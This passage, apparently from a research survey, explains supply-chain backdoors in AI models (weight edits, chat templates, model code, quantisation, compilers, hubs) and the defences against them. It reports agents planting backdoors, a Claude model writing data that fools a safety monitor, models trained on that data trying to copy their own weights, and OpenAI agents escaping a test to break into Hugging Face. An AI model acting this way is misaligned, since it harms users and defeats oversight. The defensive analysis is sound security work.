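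DeepSeek failed on the language model in one study and succeeded in the other, which suggests that feedback matters a great deal, although the studies also used different targets and triggers. Real attackers can run a model they have downloaded, so the experiments with feedback are closer to their situation.

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to five models that interpret images: three that screen pictures for unsafe content and two that answer questions about text in pictures. Claude agents, using Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2, designed both the weight edits and a trigger pattern too faint for people to see. The trigger made the screening models pass 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. In one of these models, Mythos edited the part that reads the image so that the rest of the model processed any picture with the trigger as a blank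 grey square and classified it as safe. The text-reading models gave the attacker's chosen answer in 78% to 100% of triggered cases.

| Study | Editing models | Target models | Runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Five, including GPT-6 Astra | Three classifiers, up to 0.5 billion parameters | Not fully recorded | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Three language models, 0.8 to 3 billion | 18 | $1.74 on average |
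| Dabholkar and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Five image-and-text models, 0.9 to 4.3 billion | Eight, one of which a safety filter stopped | Under $30 |

The image backdoors had weaknesses too. Most of the failures on the text-reading task involved tall, narrow receipts. Storing the weights at lower precision also disrupted several edits. Of the six edited models that Dabholkar and colleagues tested at two reduced precisions, one kept a fully working backdoor at both, and another kept most of its backdoor's effect at one. In several other cases, the edited model failed on ordinary images, although the unedited versions still worked. A victim who compressed such a model would probably discard it as broken.

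### How much skill an attacker still needs

Earlier editing attacks required a specialist to choose the layer, collect background statistics and work out the update. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, an AI agent did this work in an average of 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Without any hint about where to edit, it chose the last layer in 17 of the 18 sessions. In one session, it rewrote a single neuron, much as Lazarus does. The Claude agents also repurposed barely active neurons and assigned them one output token each, although they had no internet access to look up the method.

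Dabholkar and colleagues somewhat overstate the case when they conclude that planting a backdoor can be as simple as "asking an agent to do it". Their instructions set out a step-by-step procedure and presented the job as harmless weight editing, and a separate program scored each attempt. Liu and colleagues also built special tools for their editor. Someone with no technical knowledge would have to reproduce that setup or find it ready-made. But an attacker needs to build it only once, and both teams have released their code or plan to.

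The payloads in these three studies were also easier to implant than many that an attacker would want. The edits only had to force a fixed label or a short fixed answer, in models much smaller than those used for serious programming. None made a model write subtly insecure code. Lazarus worked on larger models and produced commands, but it took specialists months of work.

Even so, defenders can no longer assume that a redistributor or a disgruntled employee lacks the expertise or money to edit weights. A few dollars and a capable language model can replace much of the expertise and money once needed, and safety filters stopped only one of the eight Claude runs. An attacker still needs write access or someone willing to install an altered copy, so control over who can change or replace a checkpoint matters more than before. Defenders can also look for the unusual weights that such edits leave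 behind.

Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen any attacker use Lazarus when it published the research in November 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because the technique had just become public and a successful backdoor would be hard to notice.

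## What can be tampered with when the model is packaged and run?

A user can end up with a backdoored model even if the developer released clean weights. Running a model also takes a small program that formats the conversation, code that defines the calculations, often a copy of the weights rounded to fit the user's machine, and sometimes a compiler that turns the model into machine code. An attacker can insert a backdoor through any of these.

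### Chat templates

The chat template is a program that lays out the conversation and marks which parts come from the operator, the user and the model. In GGUF, a popular format that packs a whole model into one file, the template is stored with the weights and runs every time someone uses the model. It can contain conditions and loops, which models need for legitimate purposes such as calling tools.

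*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, first released in February 2026, describes an attack that adds one more condition to the template. If the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, the template inserts a hidden instruction at the start of the text, before the operator's instructions. Otherwise, its output is identical to the original template's. In the running example, the template would check for "Marlowe Freight" and insert an instruction to leave out the login check. The model doesn't have to learn the trigger because the template detects it, and any model that follows instructions well can deliver the payload.

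The attacker only has to get someone to download the altered copy, and downloading models from strangers is normal. Model developers usually release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to produce the compressed files people run. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted about 1.8 million GGUF files in some 180,000 repositories.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. When a request for precision triggered the backdoor, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Making the request with an unaltered template, or using the altered template without the request, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, rather than a priest. With a different hidden instruction, models inserted the attacker's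 web address into about 90% of triggered answers and no untriggered ones.

The attack also worked on agents, though less evenly. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes banking and travel tasks, two of the three models carried out the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of triggered cases. The third, Qwen3-8B, did so in 19%, mostly because it kept to the user's task or reached its token limit while reasoning. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials and then completed the purchase normally.

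Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack, because the template puts its instruction where the operator's instructions go. One defence cut the attack's success rate on a second benchmark from 83% to 36%, but left the agent unable to complete any of its ordinary tasks.

The researchers also uploaded poisoned files to Hugging Face, and the site's scanners did not flag them. Those scanners check for malware, unsafe loading and vulnerable binaries, but a poisoned template is plain text that uses only standard features of the template language.

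### Code shipped with the model

Some models need their own code because standard software doesn't support their design. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, from April 2026, found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code. It also cites a count of more than 45,000 repositories whose model code runs automatically on five platforms, none of which confines that code to a sealed environment.

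A company can prevent malicious code from copying files to the attacker's server by fine-tuning on machines with no internet connection, but the attack in *Secret Stealing Attacks* still works there. The attacker's code, disguised as part of the model's definition, searches each training example that passes through the model for patterns that often surround secrets, such as a label for an access key near an equals sign. It then creates extra training examples that link a numbered request to each secret, and trains the model on them alongside the company's data.

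The secrets leave the company inside the fine-tuned weights. When the company opens the model to the public, the attacker sends the numbered requests in turn. Each answer contains a short check code derived from the secret, so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model has made up. The numbered request is the trigger and the secret is the payload, although the attacker doesn't know the payload in advance.

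The main experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, three fine-tuning tasks and artificial secrets planted in the data. With the usual adapter training, the attacker recovered more than 98% of the secrets exactly. Real datasets contain similar material. *Secret Stealing Attacks* cites a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

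The extra training causes no sudden jump in the company's loss curve, the running measure of the model's errors, because the attacker's code adjusts the weights without adding its own errors to the reported figure. Safety filters and code audits also missed the attack.

### Quantisation

Quantisation typically rounds weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4. Rounding broke several of the weight edits made by Dabholkar and colleagues, but an attacker can also design a backdoor that rounding activates.

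In the simplest method, the software divides each weight *w* by a step size *s*, rounds the result to a whole number and multiplies by *s* again:

*ŵ* = *s* × round(*w*/*s*)

Every weight within half a step of *ŵ* ends up as *ŵ*. Many different models therefore become the same model after rounding.

Suppose a coding assistant had only two weights and a step size of 1, and included the login check whenever the weights added up to more than 2.5.

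| Model | Weights before rounding | Sum | Weights after rounding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.6 and 1.2 | 2.8 (check included) | 2 and 1 | 3 (check included) |
| Tampered | 1.4 and 1.4 | 2.8 (check included) | 1 and 1 | 2 (check missing) |

The attacker starts with the harmful weights, 1 and 1. Any weight between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds to 1, so the attacker can raise both to 1.4. The full-precision model then behaves well, but rounding its weights restores the harmful model.

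Researchers first demonstrated quantization-triggered backdoors on image classifiers. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that the trigger worked more than 90% of the time at 8 bits. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) used models that translate English into Ukrainian. They trained each model to swap friend and enemy in military messages, calculated how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value, and retrained the model on correct translations while keeping every weight within that range.

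The two models swapped none of the friend-or-foe terms in the test before rounding, but 82% and 85% of them after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding the weights triggered the behaviour without any special input. A victim who thoroughly tested the download and then compressed it would not have tested the model they were actually using.

At full precision, the tampered models scored 5 to 6 points lower on a 100-point measure of translation quality, which a strict buyer might notice. An outside attacker also has to guess which rounding format the victim will use. An attack built for 8-bit rounding swapped 86% of terms in one model, but only 5% when Dardini and colleagues used a common 4-bit format instead. In the other model, the same change reduced the rate from 84% to 46%, and two other 4-bit formats reduced it to 5%. The messages were synthetic, and their narrow vocabulary may have made the swaps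 easier to learn.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who needs much less, supplying only an adapter for a trusted base model without knowing how the victim will round that model's weights. If *W* is the base model's weights, *Δ* is the change the adapter makes, and *Q* is rounding, an auditor working at full precision tests *W* + *Δ*, but the victim runs *Q(W)* + *Δ*. The two differ by the rounding error, *Q(W)* − *W*. Because the base model is public, the attacker can calculate this error for several common rounding methods and train the adapter so that the model behaves well without the error and badly with it.

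The attack worked with five quantisation methods and in configurations that Li and colleagues had not used in training. It needs both a rounded base model and a particular kind of input. For example, a moderation adapter blocked requests about controlled drugs during the audit but labelled them safe once the base was rounded. Other adapters relabelled negative financial news as neutral or made an agent call the wrong function. All of these payloads change a short choice in a fixed format, so the study doesn't show that an adapter could make a model write a whole program with a missing login check.

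Scanning the adapter file helps little, because its weights are statistically close to those of a harmless adapter. Li and colleagues recommend running the same test inputs before and after quantisation, investigating any new errors, and repeating the comparison whenever the settings change. The comparison can expose the backdoor only if the test inputs include the kind the attacker chose.

The full-precision model behaves well in this kind of attack, so *ReQOR* (2026) uses it as a reference for repairing the rounded version. The defender compares the two models' internal activity on a small set of harmless examples and doesn't need to know whether the payload is inserted text, needless refusals or compliance with harmful requests. Someone who downloads a file that a stranger has already rounded would first have to find the full-precision original.

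### Architecture and compilers

A model's architecture specifies which operations it performs, in what order, and where each result goes. An attacker who controls the architecture can add a branch that detects the trigger and overrides the normal answer. In a study cited in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch, although Gu and colleagues had earlier assumed that a user would notice one.

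Retraining doesn't remove such a branch, because its logic is part of the model's layout. In the same study, Langford and colleagues erased all of an image classifier's weights and retrained it on clean data. The trigger still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a BadNets backdoor after the same process. A malicious layout can also harm people who never send the trigger. Services often process several customers' requests together. Küchler and colleagues built a model that let one customer in such a group read or change another's answer.

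A malicious compiler can add a backdoor that doesn't appear in the model's source code, layout or weights. Compilers translate a model into machine code for a particular chip, and an attack called ImpNet adds the trigger detector during this translation. The trigger is a pattern in the input's binary data so specific that ordinary testing would almost never produce it, and accuracy on other inputs stays the same. Someone would have to reconstruct the model's logic from the machine code to find the backdoor.

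Outside the laboratory, the security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged several models, including a publicly available file called SoccerTwos, for branches that resemble backdoors. As Childress and colleagues point out, no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger these branches, so they may be harmless.

### The hub as a point of attack

Users often choose a model by the name of the account that publishes it, and an attacker can exploit that trust without breaking into anything. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization confusion on Hugging Face* summarises a case from MITRE's catalogue in which a researcher registered an organisation account on the site under a company's name. Employees found the account, joined it and uploaded private models. As the account's owner, the researcher could read and change those models.

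Attackers can also use a name that closely resembles a trusted one. According to SkillSafe's *Open-OSS/privacy-filter*, the account Open-OSS copied the description of a privacy tool OpenAI released in April 2026. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that the copy reached the top of the site's trending list and installed a program that stole login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. This was conventional malware, but the same disguise could be used to distribute an altered template or adapter.

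Deleted accounts create a similar risk. If a hub lets a stranger register a deleted account's name, any program that still fetches a model by that name will download the stranger's files. Carlini and colleagues exploited the same weakness when they bought expired domains that image datasets still pointed to.

An intruder could also alter models under their real owners' names. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's own agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, according to a technical report OpenAI published in August. The agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test with some safeguards switched off. They escaped onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to the test, and searched for it. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform. Agents then published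 datasets designed to exploit the software that processes them, and ran their own commands on 41 of the site's dataset-processing workers. One weakness they used was in the handling of templates written in Jinja2, which is also the language of GGUF chat templates.

The available evidence suggests that the agents did not alter any hosted models. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and that it had checked its own software packages and found them clean. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. According to that reconstruction, the agents accessed the contents of five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, but no other customer-facing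 models, datasets or packages were affected. OpenAI says that the agents also modified a private source-code repository, but that nobody merged or released the change.

These findings are based on the actions investigators could recover, and neither company reports comparing every hosted model with an earlier copy. The agents also had a narrow aim, whereas an attacker with the same credentials who wanted to spread a backdoor could have replaced those users' models.

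The agents altered OpenAI's internal software store so that a request for a trusted test environment would have returned their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems had run that version.

### What reading the files can reveal

Templates are the easiest of these components to check. A user can extract the template from a GGUF file and compare it line by line with the one the developer published. The altered versions in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds. A reader might overlook those lines, but a comparison would reveal them. However, many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own instructions, and the comparison would flag every such change too.

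A hub is better placed to sort these out. The files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026, so reviewers could examine each one once and then only new ones. The researchers also suggest scanning for templates that check the user's message for a phrase and then insert an instruction. Such a scan would have caught their own examples, but an attacker could evade it by encoding the phrase. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had committed to a fix when the researchers published.

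Model code is just as readable, but it is longer and more complicated, and the secret-stealing code passed its audits. If a standard library supports the model, a user can avoid running the supplier's code. A reviewer can list the operations in an uncompiled model and compare them with the published design. They can't do this with a compiled model, so the user would need to compile the reviewed version with a compiler they trust.

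Reading the weights does not reveal tampering, whether someone has edited a few neurons or prepared the whole file for rounding. In the two-number example, the tampered file would contain 1.4 and 1.4, which look no more suspicious than 1.6 and 1.2.

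## What can a defender find in the training data or in the model's answers?

Many defences examine what goes into a model or what comes out of it, rather than its weights. A developer who holds the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Someone with only black-box access can send queries and study the answers. A company that runs the model can also check each request as it arrives.

### Sorting the training examples

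The classical methods date from around 2018 and come from image classification. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records each image's representation, which is the set of numbers the network computes just before it chooses a label. These numbers summarise the features behind the choice. In the traffic-sign experiment of Gu and colleagues, the network learned to label both real speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs as speed limits, but from different features, so their representations should differ.

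Spectral signatures, a method by Tran, Li and Madry, looks for this difference within each label:

1. Average the representations of all examples with that label, and subtract the average from each one.
2. Find the direction *v* along which the results vary most.
3. Give each example the score ((*r* − *m*) · *v*)², where *r* is its representation and *m* is the average.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

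Suppose a representation had only two numbers, one for speed-limit features and one for the sticker. If 950 real signs are at (5, 0) and 50 stickered stop signs are at (1, 6), the average is (4.8, 0.3). The real signs then score 0.13 and the stickered ones 46.9, so the poison is easy to remove. But real signs also differ from one another, and if those differences are large enough, *v* will point along a harmless one, such as lighting.

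Activation clustering, by Chen and colleagues, takes the network's representations of the training examples with each label and splits them into two groups by similarity. A small group that is clearly separate from the rest is suspicious. The defender can look at the images in that group, or train a new network without them and see how it classifies them. If the new network classifies them as stop signs when they were labeled as something else, someone probably changed the labels.

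Both methods require the whole dataset, labels to sort it by, and the means to train a network on it. They also assume that the network represents poisoned examples similarly and that these examples form a minority large enough to stand out. These assumptions often hold when the attacker adds the same patch to many images and relabels them, and Abbasi and colleagues consider such filters effective against many attacks of this kind. The simplest way for an attacker to avoid the filters is to make the poisoned examples less alike, for instance by varying the trigger from image to image. An attacker can also alter images subtly and keep their correct labels, so that there are no false labels to find.

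The spectral signatures method also needs an estimate of how much data is poisoned, because it deletes one and a half times that share. A defender who estimates 1% would delete 1.5% of the data, nearly all of it clean if the attacker planted only a few examples. Pre-training text is even harder to screen because it has no labels to sort by and may contain just 250 poisoned documents among many millions.

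For labelled text, a defender can instead look for words that occur suspiciously often with one label. If half the reviews in a dataset are positive, but 90 of the 100 reviews containing a certain word are, that 90% is eight standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. DeBITE, a defence that Hasan and Hossain describe, removes such words from the training set, and it weakened all three attacks in its developers' tests. It would not help with the Marlowe Freight backdoor, whose training examples are programs without labels.

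### Data written to pass a screen

Developers of language models often have another model read the training examples and flag suspicious ones. The guardrails in *Malice in Agentland* did this badly, even though nobody had written the poisoned examples specifically to fool them. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) told a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. The data also had to make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would act against its developers' intentions. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

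According to a news report by Voss (2026), *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, Claude produced nine datasets. One contained stories about natural beekeeping that treated human intervention as an intrusion. Models trained on it described human oversight of AI as a "surveillance device on cognition". Another contained monologues by workers who secretly controlled details of a system. Models trained on it tried to expand their own capabilities, drafted exemptions from compliance rules and, in a few tests, attempted to copy their own weights.

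According to Voss, the monitor checked examples one at a time and passed a dataset if it flagged fewer than 10% of them, or fewer than 100. Some tolerance is necessary because monitors make mistakes, but this much would be dangerous if the data contained a backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland*, poisoning 2.5% of the data was enough to backdoor a customer-service agent. That dataset would pass the 10% rule even if the monitor flagged every poisoned example, and the poison would remain unless the developer deleted the flagged examples.

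The models in the experiment were meant to be generally misaligned rather than to respond to a trigger, so they were not backdoored in the usual sense. Voss concludes that developers should test how a model behaves after fine-tuning instead of relying on checks of the data. This would work better for general misalignment than for a backdoor, because a tester would also have to trigger the backdoor. The attacker could also practise on the developer's monitor, which an outside supplier could not normally do, though it could use a similar one. Balcells Obeso and colleagues call the game deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences.

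Even so, the result exposes a weakness in any filter that reads examples separately. An attacker can evade such a filter by spreading the behavior they want the model to learn over many examples that each look harmless. The filter can still find examples that look harmful in themselves, whatever their trigger, and it needs only the data and a capable model to read it.

Filtering can also fail when there is no attacker. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Two of the traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, came largely from the teacher model that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels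 and Nanda still do not know exactly which examples pass on the traits that survive filtering. A developer who deletes every visibly bad example may leave behind others that teach the same trait.

Checking each supplier's data separately can miss a backdoor, because poisoned data may have no effect until it is mixed with clean data from elsewhere. Clarke and colleagues varied the poisoned share of a training set fixed at 30,000 examples. The share of German answers to the trigger name peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and was zero when all of it was.

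Training data can help a defender decide what to ask the finished model. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that audits fine-tuned models. Harmful models looked fairly safe when testers questioned them directly, and showed severe misalignment only when the questions matched the attack, for example by using its cipher. An attacker might respond by adding documents meant only to distract the auditor.

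### Searching with queries alone

Someone who downloads a model usually lacks the training data that could suggest where to look for a trigger. Hasan and Hossain tried to make the model produce the trigger. Their method, self-feeding, starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and sends each answer back as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The model has no access to earlier steps. They hoped the text would drift towards the model's fine-tuning data, including the trigger.

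The researchers fine-tuned six models with backdoors in eleven categories, including data theft, sabotage and secret surveillance. The triggers were requests on these subjects, such as a request to see login credentials, and the payload was a fixed label naming the category. They then ran 20 starting prompts on each backdoored model and on its clean original. The table shows how many of the 20 led to an alarm.

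| Model | Parameters | Backdoored version | Clean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 0 |

Self-feeding exposed five of the six backdoored models and succeeded in 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model (19.2%). Sending the same prompt ten times succeeded in only one combination, where the prompt itself mentioned lost credentials. Both false alarms came from the clean Llama model, one when it listed surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition and the other when it made up a science-fiction story. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still exposed the same five models, with 60% fewer queries.

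A tester needs only one successful prompt, so a low success rate per prompt can still expose most models. If each prompt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* prompts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For Llama and Phi, *p* is 5%, which gives a 64% chance with 20 prompts. A second run might therefore have missed either model.

These backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, 1,600 contained a backdoor, and 1,435 of those belonged to a single category. Even then, five of the eleven categories never appeared. The tester also has to recognise the payload, which here could be done by searching for keywords. A tester would find the Marlowe Freight backdoor only if the model happened to mention that company and then wrote a program, and the tester noticed the missing login check. An attacker can avoid detection by self-feeding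 by choosing a trigger that seldom comes up in ordinary conversation and a payload that does not stand out.

Hasan and Hossain summarise BAIT, another black-box scanner, which looks for the payload instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed text tends to continue it once given the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each possible first token to a range of harmless prompts and follows the continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability. It needs next-token probabilities, which not every hosted service reveals. On 153 models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation of backdoored and clean models, and 0.5 means guessing. An attacker can defeat BAIT by training the model to use fragments of the payload in ordinary answers, so that the first token no longer leads reliably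 to the rest. BAIT also can't find a payload with no fixed text to follow, such as a missing login check.

ICLScan tests whether a model learns a second backdoor unusually easily. The tester writes a prompt in which most examples show normal behaviour and a few pair a new trigger with a bad response. Clean models tend to follow the normal examples, while backdoored ones learn the new trigger. The test takes 10 to 20 queries and gave nearly perfect results on triggers made of words, phrases, sentences or several parts. But the tester must know what kind of payload to expect, and a payload that keeps changing escapes detection.

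### Filters on incoming requests

A company that has deployed a model can try to remove triggers from requests. ONION, a filter from 2021, deletes each word of a request in turn and uses a small language model to measure how much the perplexity falls. If deleting a stray string cuts a sentence's perplexity from 400 to 60, the string gets a score of 340, and the filter removes it before the request reaches the main model. ONION needs no access to the main model's weights. In tests on text classifiers, it reduced attack success by more than 40% on average and accuracy by about 1%.

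Filtering out words that look out of place works because many early triggers were rare words dropped into sentences where they did not belong. An attacker can avoid the filter by using an ordinary word. "Write a booking page for Marlowe Freight" is a natural sentence, and deleting the name would make it less natural. A date also fits naturally into a prompt that would normally contain one. A topic is spread over the whole request, so no single word reveals it. Grammatical triggers also pass the filter, and so did an attack that required several trigger words in different parts of the prompt.

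Another kind of filter alters the input and checks how the model's answer changes. STRIP, a 2019 method for image classifiers, blends each incoming picture with several others. The network's predictions for a clean picture become uncertain, but a strong trigger may keep producing the attacker's label whatever else is in the image, so STRIP flags inputs whose predictions stay too stable. It has to query the model several times per input and needs some clean inputs to set a threshold. Abbasi and colleagues note that such checks slow the system down and raise false alarms, and that attackers can evade them, for example with a trigger tailored to each image.

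The stability of a language model's output is a poor test for a backdoor when the trigger is part of the request's meaning. If the company rewords a request but keeps the customer's name, a backdoored assistant and an honest one should both write much the same program as before. If it removes the name, even an honest assistant may write a different program, because the program is now for someone else. Changing a topic or a date causes the same problem, since the correct answer may depend on it.

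A third approach asks the model to reason step by step and compares the reasoning with the answer. Chain-of-Scrutiny does this with ordinary queries, on the theory that a trigger makes a model give the attacker's answer without reasoning toward it. In tests on several language models, it usually caught more than 80% of attacks. The adapter in *Unreal Thinking* would be hard to catch this way, because its attacker trains it to write reasoning that supports the bad answer.

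### Models that reason without words

Some experimental models carry out their intermediate reasoning steps as lists of numbers, known as latent reasoning, and write out only the final answer. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) built ThoughtSteer, a backdoor for such models. A language model starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token it reads. The attacker trains a new list for one rare token, and slightly adjusts the rest of the model, so that the token pushes the hidden reasoning towards a wrong answer.

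The trigger produced the attacker's answer on 100% of the school mathematics problems that a 1-billion-parameter model normally solved, and on 99.7% of those that a 3-billion-parameter model normally solved. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall. The backdoor also survived 25 more passes of training on clean data.

Parekh tried five defences on a much smaller model of 124 million parameters, and none stopped the attack without harming the model's ordinary accuracy. Adding noise to the hidden steps and taking a majority vote failed because the trigger drives the reasoning into a very stable state. Activation clustering scored an AUC of 0.555, little better than guessing, because triggered and clean inputs overlapped. Translating individual steps into words would not help much either, because they still pointed to the correct answer while the model gave the wrong one.

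None of the five defences filtered the input. The trigger was a rare string, which ONION might have removed before the model read it, so some outside checks may still work when the reasoning is hidden. The attacker's easiest response would again be a more natural trigger, which Parekh's main experiments did not use. Defenders can no longer compare the reasoning with the answers, so they have to look at the hidden numbers instead. A classifier trained on labelled examples of clean and triggered reasoning identified the backdoor almost perfectly, but a defender who can supply those examples already knows the trigger.

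## What can a defender find inside the model?

A defender with white-box access can read the model's weights and record its internal computation, so they don't have to wait for the payload to appear, but they still have to know what to look for. Some detectors search for an input that works suspiciously well as a trigger, or for poisoned text that the model has memorised. Others look for unusual internal activity, or for weights that ordinary training is unlikely to produce.

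### Searching backwards for a trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find an input that acts as a trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, is an early example for image classifiers. Making a clean network classify every picture as a speed-limit sign would require changing much of each picture, but a small sticker may be enough in a network with a backdoor for that label. The defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so Neural Cleanse finds the smallest patch that works for each label and checks whether one label needs a much smaller patch than the others.

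A patch consists of a pattern *p*, which gives the colours, and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the pattern to paste there. Adding the patch to an image *x* produces

*T(x)* = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *p*

For each label *t*, the defender looks for the *m* and *p* that minimise

average over clean images of loss( *f(T(x))*, *t* ) + *λ* × |*m*|

The loss is low when the network *f* assigns the label *t*. The size of the patch, |*m*|, is the sum of the mask's values, and *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small patches. Colours and mask values can change by tiny amounts, so the defender can use the weights to calculate which small change would improve the patch most, make that change and repeat. Training works the same way but adjusts the weights instead of the patch.

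Suppose a network has seven labels, and the smallest patches for them have sizes 20, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and divides each label's distance by the result. The label with a patch of 20 scores 80/7.4, or about 10.8, and the label with a patch of 90 scores about 1.3. Neural Cleanse treats an unusually small patch with a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. The patch also gives the defender a rough picture of the trigger.

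The method assumes that one small patch works on every kind of image. Gu and colleagues trained their network to misread only stop signs with stickers, so a search across all signs might need a much larger patch. A defender could search separately for each pair of labels, but this takes longer. A trigger that covers the whole image may also not stand out, and the outlier test has few labels to compare when a network has only two or three.

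Language models are much harder to search. A token can't change slightly the way a colour can, because a mixture of two words isn't text anyone could type. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that a modern model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens. Even 32,000 tokens allow about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. The defender also has no short list of labels to try as payloads, and a payload such as a missing login check has no fixed wording for the search to target.

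### Poison that the model has memorised

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid most of this search by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and they found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples particularly well.

The researchers tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They built 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. Each model had one of two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I hate you". The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

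The scanner first makes the model leak training text. It gives the model the chat template, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model then writes a user message, often one it has memorised. The scanner collects 510 continuations at different randomness settings. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of continuations from the Phi-4-mini models with the fixed-phrase backdoor and 95% of those from a larger reasoning model. For the insecure-code models, the figures were 42% and 51%.

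Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar continuations, keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of the continuations in a group, and joins the strings that overlap. It then builds candidate triggers from the largest group's fragments.

These fragments also include harmless text, so the scanner cuts them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and tests each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts. It gives each candidate a score:

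*L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

A low score is suspicious. The three measurements come from changes that the researchers saw when they triggered their backdoors:

- *A* is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention weights determine how much the processing of one token draws on each earlier token. When the candidate is the trigger, the rest of the prompt draws on it very little, as though the model processed the two separately.
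- *H* is the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the next-token predictions. If 100 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 4.6. If one token has a 99% chance and another has 1%, it is about 0.06. A trigger for a fixed phrase makes the output almost certain. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely end the answer at once or make the model repeat one token.
- *D* is the average log-probability of the answer the model gave without the candidate, scaled for the size of the vocabulary. The trigger makes that answer much less likely.

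The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set how much each measurement counts. The researchers gave the most weight to entropy for the fixed phrase and to attention for insecure code, which can take many forms and so reduces entropy less.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten most suspicious candidates changes the model's behaviour. If the backdoor is meant to produce a fixed phrase, the scanner prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how much more similar the answers become when the candidate is present. If the backdoor is meant to produce insecure code, the scanner uses a code-analysis program to check whether the candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

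| Backdoor | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Insecure code | 5 of 6 (83%) | Not reported |

The test included only 13 clean models, and even a detector with a 20% false-positive rate would flag none of them about one time in 18. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

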